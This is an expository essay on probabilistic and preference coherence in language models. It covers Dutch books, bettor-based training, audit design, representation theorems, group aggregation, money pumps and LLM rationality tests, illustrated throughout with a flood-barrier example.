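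A model can be predictable in this way and still misapply instructions. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision as a probability threshold of one third, as a bet that wins twice the stake, and as a choice where missing an event is twice as bad as a false alarm. The weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was presented as a bet. Their answers depended on the same underlying estimate in every version, but in different ways. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest model they examined for it, GPT-5.6 Terra.

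The underlying estimate can also change while a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models each reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two sessions with the same model can therefore disagree because the model reached different conclusions, even if its choices within each session fit its stated probability. This disagreement is still a conflict for an office that uses several sessions for one decision.

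### Training models to follow their own probabilities

Small models are much less reliable. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They used 200 cases from 20 topics, such as students at risk of dropping out. For each case, they first asked for a probability without mentioning costs, then described a decision in eight ways, with five combinations of costs.

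Acting is the correct choice when the probability that action is needed is above F/(F + M), where F is the loss from acting unnecessarily and M is the loss from failing to act when needed. For the barrier, building unnecessarily wastes 3.9 and failing to build before a flood loses an extra 6.1, so the threshold is 3.9/(3.9 + 6.1), or 0.39.

When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and half of their choices contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Mentioning costs also changed the probabilities, by about 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain, although costs are not evidence of whether an event will happen.

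The researchers then trained each model on examples that paired its original probability with the choice that followed from it. The training didn't use the true outcomes, so it could make the models' choices follow their probabilities but couldn't directly make those probabilities more accurate.

The training carried over well to new subjects. For five of the six models trained to answer directly, the error rate on unfamiliar subjects was within 0.03 of the rate on familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower. The training carried over less well to new descriptions of the costs. When it left out a type of description, such as bets and trades, 16 to 43 per cent of choices of that type still contradicted the stated probability. Models trained to write out their reasoning made fewer mistakes overall, and three of them erred on fewer than 2 per cent of choices with familiar descriptions. But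 on unfamiliar types of description, three of the six did worse than before training.

The probabilities showed the opposite pattern. After models were trained to answer directly, describing the costs in a new way barely changed their probabilities, but they shifted two to three times as much on a new subject as on a familiar one. An auditor should therefore test unfamiliar subjects and unfamiliar descriptions separately.

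Training also made the models better at identifying which costs, if any, were missing. Before training, the models answering directly were correct in 11 to 43 per cent of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma model was correct in 85 per cent of cases and the other five models in at least 93 per cent. For five of the six models, the best system used one trained model to check that the costs were complete and another to make the choice.

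### Training against a bettor

Another approach is to penalise conflicts directly. Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on factual questions while a simulated bettor looked for sure profits. The bettor could exploit conflicts between the model's probabilities for a statement and its negation, or between its answers to the same question in Russian and English. The model's penalty grew with the bettor's profit.

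In two of these four runs, the model became coherent, but its accuracy on questions such as "if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, is A taller than C?" fell to the level of guessing. Dragonevskiy found that models could collapse by giving everything a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but no longer tracked the truth. The bettor cannot exploit either kind of collapse.

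Dragonevskiy then added a second penalty, the Brier score on statements known to be true or false. The table compares the results on new statements.

| Training | Runs | Typical sure profit from negations | Accuracy on chains of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 0.73 |
| Factual questions | 10 | 0.282 | 0.94 |
| Factual questions and bettor | 4 | 0.003 | 0.70 |
| Factual questions, bettor and Brier penalty | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.91 |

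With the Brier penalty, eight of the ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set beforehand. The bettor's penalty had a lower weight in these runs, but four more runs at its original weight also stayed accurate, so the lower weight alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The Brier penalty without the bettor reduced the profit from negations to 0.118, so it accounts for part of the improvement in the last row. The profit from asking in two languages fell only with the bettor, from 0.116 to 0.041.

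With a model of 7 billion parameters, one run in four collapsed again. Changing the weights on the penalties prevented this in four further runs, which suggests that the weights need to be adjusted for each model size. A low score can also be misleading. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model's typical sure profit was almost zero on many checks, but the model was close to certain about nearly everything.

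Dragonevskiy also tried repairing an untrained model's answers by moving them to the nearest coherent ones. This raised the share of correct answers from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent for statements paired with their negations but lowered it from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent for pairs of equivalent statements. The accuracy guarantee for repairs doesn't rule out such a drop, because it covers scores such as the Brier score, not the share of answers on the right side of 0.5.

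### Whether next-word predictors must be open to Dutch books

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that no amount of scaling will make these models fully coherent, because they choose words by how likely the words are to come next. Suppose a model is asked, in separate sessions, how likely A is, how likely B is, and how likely it is that one or the other happens, where A and B can't both happen. The model spreads its expectations over three sets of answers, each of them coherent:

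| Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives the likeliest answer, it gives 30 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. But it also gives 30 per cent for "A or B", because two of the sets agree on that figure and their combined weight of 0.6 exceeds the 0.4 for 70 per cent. If these answers are treated as prices for $100 tickets, the model buys tickets on A and B for a total of $70 and sells a ticket on "A or B" for $30. The tickets' payouts cancel, so the model loses $40 whatever happens. Goldstein makes a similar argument about models' preferences.

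The argument applies to questions asked in separate sessions. As Goldstein acknowledges, a model that can see its earlier answers could give 70 per cent for "A or B". This fits the near-zero profit that Andrews and Sarkar found when they asked all their questions together.

The argument also works only if the model could give any of several percentages. Goldstein expects this because training rewards models for spreading probability over the many ways a text could continue. But GPT-OSS-120B gave the same percentage all five times for 95 per cent of its questions. If a model did choose at random from the table, averaging many of its answers would give 21, 25 and 46 per cent, which are coherent. Andrews and Sarkar found that averaging five answers helped only a little, so Goldstein's mechanism probably explains little of the conflict they measured.

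Dragonevskiy describes a more plausible source of conflict. Suppose half of the reports in a model's training data come from authors who say a river will flood and half from authors who say it won't. The first group writes formally 80 per cent of the time and the second group 20 per cent. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give a flood a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. A bettor can buy a ticket on the flood at 0.2 and sell it at 0.8, gaining 0.6 whether or not the river floods. Training on more data of the same kind won't remove the conflict.

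These answers correctly predict the text, because style in the training data is evidence about the author, but a user's style is not evidence about the river. The problem therefore comes from using text predictions as forecasts. A designer can reduce it with training that compares answers across styles, much as Dragonevskiy's bettor compared them across languages. Neither argument rules out a coherent system built around a next-word predictor, since a program could collect the model's answers and repair them before anyone acts on them.

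### Designing an audit

To check a model's advice on the flood barrier, an auditor would ask for the probabilities of "flood" and "no flood" in separate sessions. The questions should define both outcomes and state that exactly one will happen, as Li and colleagues did with their labels. Otherwise the model may reasonably assign some probability to a third outcome. The auditor would then vary the wording and add irrelevant details, and also ask both questions together to see whether any conflict disappears.

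In further sessions, the auditor would ask whether to build at several prices, describing each price both as a cost and as a bet. If one question gives a flood probability of 0.3 and the other gives 0.5, the advice may depend on the question only for prices between 3 and 5. The share of real decisions in that range matters more to the planning office than the size of the sure profit.

Every question needs to be asked more than once, because random variation alone can create a conflict. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice. For each pair of opposite questions, they divided the difference between the two totals by √2. The average of these figures estimates how far a coherent model's totals would be from 1 if it had the same random variation. If the barrier model's totals were 0.80 and 0.83, the figure would be about 0.02, far too small to explain a gap of 0.2. Jev's gaps were about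 five times as large as its random variation would produce.

The auditor should keep the exact model version, the full prompts, the list of logical relations and all the answers, unrounded and including failed ones. Smolin and Wilder could use only 63 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases, because in the others at least one of the 16 answers was unreadable. Dragonevskiy had to discard the first run because one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that also begins the Russian word for "true", so the program recorded answers the wrong way round. Comparing answers to the same questions in different formats exposed the error, which the check for missing answers hadn't caught.

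## When the objective is inconsistent too

The barrier example has so far assumed that the planner's values are consistent. The barrier costs 3.9, a flood costs 10, and only the probabilities conflict. But an agent's values can conflict too. If nobody has asked the agent for its probabilities, an analyst has to infer both its probabilities and its values from the same choices, and it can be hard to tell which of the two made the choices inconsistent.

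### Reading credences off choices

Frank Ramsey proposed a method for inferring credences in 1926, which Neth (2023) reconstructs in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*. Take a gamble that gives a good outcome b if some event happens and a bad outcome w otherwise. Then find a sure outcome m that the agent considers exactly as good as the gamble. If the agent maximises expected utility, with utility function u, then

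credence in the event = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

Not building the barrier is a gamble of this kind, which costs 0 if the river doesn't flood and 10 if it does. If utility is minus the cost, a planner who would pay at most 3.9 to avoid the gamble has a credence of (10 − 3.9)/10 = 0.61 that the river won't flood.

A *representation theorem* states when such a method must succeed. Leonard Savage's version assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms. For example, the agent can compare any two options and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If all the axioms hold, exactly one probability distribution, combined with a utility function, reproduces every preference as a comparison of expected utilities.

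Real people break the axioms. In one experiment that Neth describes, subjects chose between two lotteries:

| | $12 | $14 | $90 | $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 5% | 5% | – | 90% |
| Second lottery | 10% | – | 5% | 85% |

For any sum, the first lottery is at least as likely as the second to pay that much or more, but most subjects chose the second. No expected-utility maximiser who prefers more money would do that, so the standard theorems assign these subjects no credences, not even about tomorrow's weather. Neth objects that they clearly still have opinions. The theorems also make decision theory useless as advice, because if we can find someone's credences only by assuming that they already maximise expected utility, we can never use those credences to correct their choices.

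### Neth's proposal and the planner

Neth's solution is to look only at very simple bets, in which the agent wins a fixed prize if some event happens. An agent who would rather have the prize depend on X than on Y considers X more likely. These comparisons have to meet four main conditions:

- The size of the prize makes no difference to which event the agent prefers to bet on.
- The agent can compare any two such bets, and the comparisons are never circular.
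- A sure prize is at least as good as one that depends on an event, which is at least as good as no prize.
- If the agent prefers a bet on X to a bet on Y, the preference stays the same when both bets also pay on a further event that overlaps with neither.

To turn the comparisons into numbers, the agent needs a fine enough scale. Ten coin tosses, for example, can come out in 1,024 ways. Suppose a planner considers these equally likely, and would rather bet on a flood than on any 307 of them, but would rather bet on 308 of them than on a flood. The planner's credence in a flood is then between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30. More tosses narrow the interval, and in the limit only one number is left.

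This test ignores complicated options, so someone can pass it even if they chose the worse lottery, have no preference between two careers, or prefer one complicated investment to another for bad reasons. An adviser can work out such a person's credences from simple bets and then use them to recommend an investment.

The planner with credences of 0.3 in a flood and 0.5 in no flood can't meet Neth's conditions if the planner's bets match those credences. The conditions imply that if a bet on a flood is as good as a bet on 30 per cent of the coin sequences, a bet on no flood must be as good as a bet on the other 70 per cent. The planner treats it as equal to a bet on 50 per cent. Neth proved that, for agents who aren't indifferent between all outcomes, the conditions are both necessary and sufficient for the comparisons to behave like probabilities, and accepts that the theory doesn't cover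 agents whose credences don't add up. The theory also needs infinitely many possible worlds to make the scale fine enough. The proposal therefore helps agents whose values or reasoning are confused but whose simplest judgements of likelihood are consistent. The planner still needs one of the methods from the earlier sections.

### When choices cannot separate belief from value

Simple bets reveal a person's credences only if the prize is worth the same to them whichever event they bet on. A planner might prefer a bet that pays out after a flood because the town would need the money then, not because they think a flood is likely.

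Utilities that vary in this way are *state-dependent*. The expected utility of an act becomes the sum, over the states s, of

p(s) × u_s(the outcome of the act in s),

and only the product of the two terms affects the choice. We can double a state's probability weight and halve all the utilities in that state, and every product stays the same. Starting from 0.3 for a flood and 0.7 for no flood, doubling the first weight gives 0.6 and 0.7, which we divide by 1.3 to get probabilities of 0.46 and 0.54. With costs after a flood halved, the expected cost of building falls from 3.9 to 3.0 and that of not building from 3.0 to 2.3. Both have shrunk by the same factor of 1.3, so the planner makes the same choice, here and in every other decision. No record of choices, however long, can distinguish a credence of 0.3 from one of 0.46 unless we assume something about the utilities.

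This matters when somebody infers a conflict from behaviour. Suppose the planner states a credence of 0.3 in a flood but is willing to pay up to 5 for the barrier. If money matters equally in all weather, paying 5 implies a credence of 0.5, which contradicts the stated 0.3. But suppose that money matters k times as much after a flood, when the town has to rehouse people. With p as the probability of a flood, the most the planner should pay is

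10kp / (kp + 1 − p).

If p is 0.3 and k is 2.33, this is 5. The planner's beliefs are then consistent, and "repairing" them would be a mistake. At a price of 3.9 the planner should build, even though a flood probability of 0.3 seemed to count against building.

State-dependent utility can't explain every conflict, though. The same planner's fair price is kp/(kp + 1 − p) for a ticket that pays 1 after a flood and (1 − p)/(kp + 1 − p) for a ticket that pays 1 otherwise. These prices add up to 1 for any k, so if the planner prices the two tickets at 0.3 and 0.5, the need for money after a flood doesn't explain the inconsistency.

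The simplest way to separate belief from value is to ask for the credence directly and observe the choice as well. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) tests language models this way. The analyst then has to trust the stated credence.

### Objectives built from parts that disagree

An organisation or a program may assemble its objective from several people's judgements, and those people may disagree about the facts and about what matters. Suppose an engineer and a treasurer both advise on the barrier:

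| | Probability of a flood | Damage from a flood | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.3 | 12.5 | 3.75 |
| Treasurer | 0.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Average of each column | 0.4 | 10 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Both advisers reject a barrier costing 3.9, but a program meant to represent them builds it if it averages their probabilities and their values separately.

A cleverer formula than averaging wouldn't solve this in general. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered methods that work for whatever the members believe and value. They assumed that:

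- the group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on their utilities;
- if the members agree on the probabilities, the group adopts them;
- the group never chooses an act when every member prefers another available one.

They proved that the group must then always use one member's probabilities. Doing so isn't enough by itself, because if the program adopts the treasurer's 0.5 but keeps the average damage of 10, the expected damage is 5 and the program still builds.

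In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) dropped the requirement to combine beliefs and values separately. He assumed that each member and the group satisfy Savage's axioms, and that the group follows the members' unanimous preferences. If the members' probabilities and utilities are diverse enough, the group's preferences must be those of a single member. Under a stronger unanimity condition, the group must also adopt one member's strict preference if nobody opposes it, and then no group preferences satisfy all the assumptions.

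The two advisers show why. The obvious way to respect unanimity is to average their expected costs, which gives 3.75 for not building, so the program doesn't build. But now compare how this objective treats two losses. The first is a payment of 1. The second is the loss of the buildings that a flood would destroy, which might also burn down in a season without one. Each entry is the average of the two advisers' figures after multiplying by their probabilities:

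| | In a flood | Without a flood |
|---|---|---|
| A payment of 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Loss of the buildings | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Buildings as a multiple of the payment | 9.4 | 10.4 |

The program does not assign the buildings a single value, since they are worth a different multiple in each column. With one probability distribution and one utility function, the probability would cancel and the multiples would be the same. The engineer, who cares more about the buildings, also has more say about what happens without a flood.

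In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) question whether a group should always follow a unanimous preference. They imagine two men who agree to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to each man, losing −5 and calling off the duel 0, and that each puts his own chance of winning at 0.85. The duel is then worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 to each, so both want to fight.

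The two men can't both be right about their chances. If q is the first man's actual chance of winning, the duel is worth q − 5(1 − q) to him and (1 − q) − 5q to his opponent, which adds up to −4 for every q. They agree to fight only because their beliefs about who will win contradict each other, and a third party who cared about both men would have good reason to stop them.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to follow unanimous preferences only in choices where the members agree on the relevant probabilities. Under this weaker condition, if the members and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, the group can have one probability distribution that combines the members' distributions and one utility function that combines their utilities. The averaging program works this way, and it can overrule both advisers about the barrier without violating the condition, because they reject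 the barrier for incompatible reasons.

The group could also keep full unanimity and let its utilities depend on the state, as the averaged expected costs did. That objective would also let the duel go ahead, since each man values it at 0.10 by his own estimate. Another option is for the members to try to settle the facts first. If the engineer and the treasurer compared their evidence and agreed on 0.4, the engineer would expect damage of 5 and want the barrier, while the treasurer would expect damage of 3 and oppose it. They would no longer be unanimous, and they could see that they disagree about values, which they should have been discussing. For an optimiser, the restricted condition seems the best default, because it keeps the estimate of the flood separate from the importance of the damage, so an auditor can check each of them.

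### Money pumps

A *money pump* exploits conflicting preferences, much as a Dutch book exploits conflicting credences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. The professor starts with A, and a dean charges $20 for each swap, first to C, then to B, then back to A. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

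A professor who knew the dean's plan could avoid this by swapping A for C and then stopping. Gustafsson therefore puts the payment first. The professor starts with A and knows that the offers will come in this order:

1. Pay $20 to keep A, and the offers end.
2. Otherwise take B, and the offers end.
3. Otherwise take C, or keep A at no cost.

Reasoning backwards, the professor sees that they would take C at the third step. So the second step is a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first step is therefore a choice between B and A minus $20. If the professor prefers A to B by more than $20, they pay the $20, although refusing every offer would have left them with A without paying anything.

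The argument depends on a principle Gustafsson calls *Decision-Tree Separability*, on which the rationality of a choice depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those already refused. A professor who could stick to a plan of refusing everything would escape.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) extends the idea from circular preferences to exchange rates. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples for nothing. No fixed value of an orange in apples justifies all three trades. The essay concludes that an agent who doesn't waste things it wants must act as if it had consistent utilities, though perfect consistency usually takes too much computation in complicated problems.

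### Preferences with gaps

Alice's mistake was to trade at inconsistent rates. An agent might instead have no rate at all for some pairs of goods. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* gives the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent who is indifferent between them should prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, but an agent with a *preferential gap* may still have no preference after the dollar is added. Such an agent violates *completeness*, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options, so no utility function can represent their preferences.

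A gap can also lead to a loss. An agent who owns the egg might swap it for the album, then later swap the album for the egg less a dollar. The agent had no preference against either swap, but would rather have kept the egg than end up with the egg less a dollar. According to the essay, nothing forces the agent to make the second swap. The essay proposes never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, an agent who has given up the egg keeps the album when offered the egg less a dollar.

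If the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards, the policy protects it from every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences. The policy does this without ever requiring the agent to act against a preference.

Gustafsson's book has a pump designed for cautious agents with gaps. The agent owns the egg, and the offers are:

1. Pay $1 to keep the egg, and the offers end.
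2. Otherwise pay $2 to keep the egg, and the offers end.
3. Otherwise take the album, and the offers end.
4. Otherwise choose between the egg at no cost and the album less $1.

Suppose the agent avoids any step that could lead to something worse and couldn't lead to anything better. At the fourth step it might choose either option, so refusing the album at the third step risks ending up with the album less $1. It therefore takes the album. That makes the second step a choice between the album and the egg less $2, and the agent might take either. Refusing the first offer risks paying $2 instead of $1, with no chance of getting anything the agent prefers, so it pays $1 for an egg it already had.

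An agent who follows the essay's policy avoids this too. Having refused to pay $1, it will not pay $2, so refusing the first offer can't lead it to pay more later. Gustafsson would answer that, by Decision-Tree Separability, the refused offer shouldn't count because it is no longer available. Elga's objection about Sally rests on a similar idea. It has some force as a claim about perfect rationality, but a designer can build a program that remembers what it has refused. The policy is harder to apply to a language model that handles each offer in a new session.

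Some critics reply that the policy makes the agent's preferences complete in practice. It does narrow the agent's options within one series of offers, but in a new decision the agent might still choose either the egg plus $1 or the album plus $1. By contrast, an agent who was indifferent between the egg plus $1 and the plain album would always choose the album plus $1.

### Testing the preferences of language models

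Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of language models on four axioms, which together are enough for an expected-utility representation:

| Axiom | Test | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same pair twice in opposite orders, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow | No clear answer, or an answer that depends on the order |
| Transitivity | All three pairs from a set of three options | A circular preference |
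| Continuity | $20 for sure, or a gamble between $30 and $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 | Switching between the options more than once |
| Independence | Two options, then the same two with an equal chance of a third outcome mixed into both | A reversed preference |

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering violated the axioms less often than models that didn't. Asking a model to act out an emotion lowered its compliance with the axioms only modestly, but a model told to be afraid almost never gambled. A prompt can therefore change a model's apparent preferences without making its choices much less consistent.

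The prompts for the continuity and independence tests told the models to maximise their money, so a model could pass by following the instruction, whatever it would otherwise prefer. The completeness test let models answer "indifferent" but didn't check whether adding a dollar to one option broke the tie, so a model with preferential gaps could pass.

In another experiment, Tak and colleagues asked a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, for the lowest price at which it would sell household items such as a mug, and the most it would pay for them. People usually ask more to sell a thing than they would pay for it, but the model's average selling price was $5.17 and its average buying price was $7.89. A trader who could hold the model to both prices could use it as a money pump, gaining $2.72 on average by buying an item from it and selling the item back.

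Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) linked inconsistency directly to exploitation in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*. According to Andrews's summary in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), they built Dutch books from models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their circular preferences, then tried to correct the models' answers.

How often circular preferences occur seems to depend on the model and the subject. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral choices each. In 36 of the 60 cases, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles, but in only 8 did the model follow the ranking decisively, making each choice at least nine times in ten. GPT-5.2 did best, fitting a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and following it decisively in 6. An earlier test of ten Llama models, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using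 the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), found violations of transitivity only in versions trained for chat or instructions. This is some evidence against Goldstein's argument that predicting the next word is enough to make preferences circular, although a limited set of choices could have missed some cycles.

Andrews proposes more systematic tests, based on theorems that apply to a finite list of choices. One of the three is the search for Dutch books that Andrews and Sarkar used. Another checks values without probabilities. Suppose a model has 10 to spend on sand and gravel at two different sets of prices:

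| Price of sand and gravel | What the model buys | Cost of its other purchase at these prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 sand, 4 gravel | 8 |
| 2 and 1 | 4 sand, 2 gravel | 8 |

Each time, the model could have bought the other combination and had 2 left over. Each choice therefore implies that the model prefers what it bought, so the two choices contradict each other. To score the conflict, the test counts an alternative as affordable only if it costs no more than a share e of the budget. The score is the value of e below which the contradiction disappears, which is 0.8 here and 1 for consistent choices. In a 2023 study that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in each of four domains, but the study used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself.

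The third test checks beliefs and values together. Suppose a model spends its budget on flood tickets and no-flood tickets, each of which pays 1 if it wins. In the first round both cost 0.5, and the model buys more flood tickets. In the second, a flood ticket costs 0.3 and a no-flood ticket 0.7, and it buys more no-flood tickets. If the model dislikes risk and values money equally whether or not it floods, the first purchase implies a flood probability of at least 0.5 and the second a probability of at most 0.3. No single belief and utility function can explain both purchases, and the test detects this without asking the model for a probability. Under a looser version that allows state-dependent utility, both purchases can be consistent for some buyers, such as one who had more to spend in the second round and mainly needed a fixed sum after a flood.

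Andrews found no published use of the third test on language models and reports no new experiment. Andrews proposes using the scores as penalties in training as well as for evaluation, but emphasises that a model with a perfect score could still have a terrible objective, because the tests check only whether some objective fits.

### When an optimiser's objective must become coherent

*There are no coherence theorems* points out that none of the theorems usually cited establishes that any sufficiently capable optimiser will end up maximising expected utility. Researchers sometimes argue that it will, because it would otherwise pursue strategies that are worse by its own standards. Of the theorems cited, Savage's doesn't involve losses. The Dutch book theorems do, but they constrain credences, not preferences. By the complete class theorem, a policy avoids being dominated exactly when it maximises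 expected utility for some probability distribution, but the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson's arguments do support the axioms, but they depend on Decision-Tree Separability, and they concern what rationality requires rather than what training produces.

To close the gap, someone would have to prove that training or competition exposes an agent to offers that exploit its particular inconsistencies, often enough to change it. They would also have to prove that the agent responds by adopting a complete and consistent ranking, rather than by remembering what it has refused or declining to trade. None of the results above shows either.

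The evidence from existing models is mixed. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues in which larger models largely satisfied the expected-utility axioms, and a 2026 study by Ajayi and colleagues that found substantial incoherence in further tests. Even if a model passed every test, that would show only that some objective fits the choices it made in those tests, and its next choice could still contradict them.
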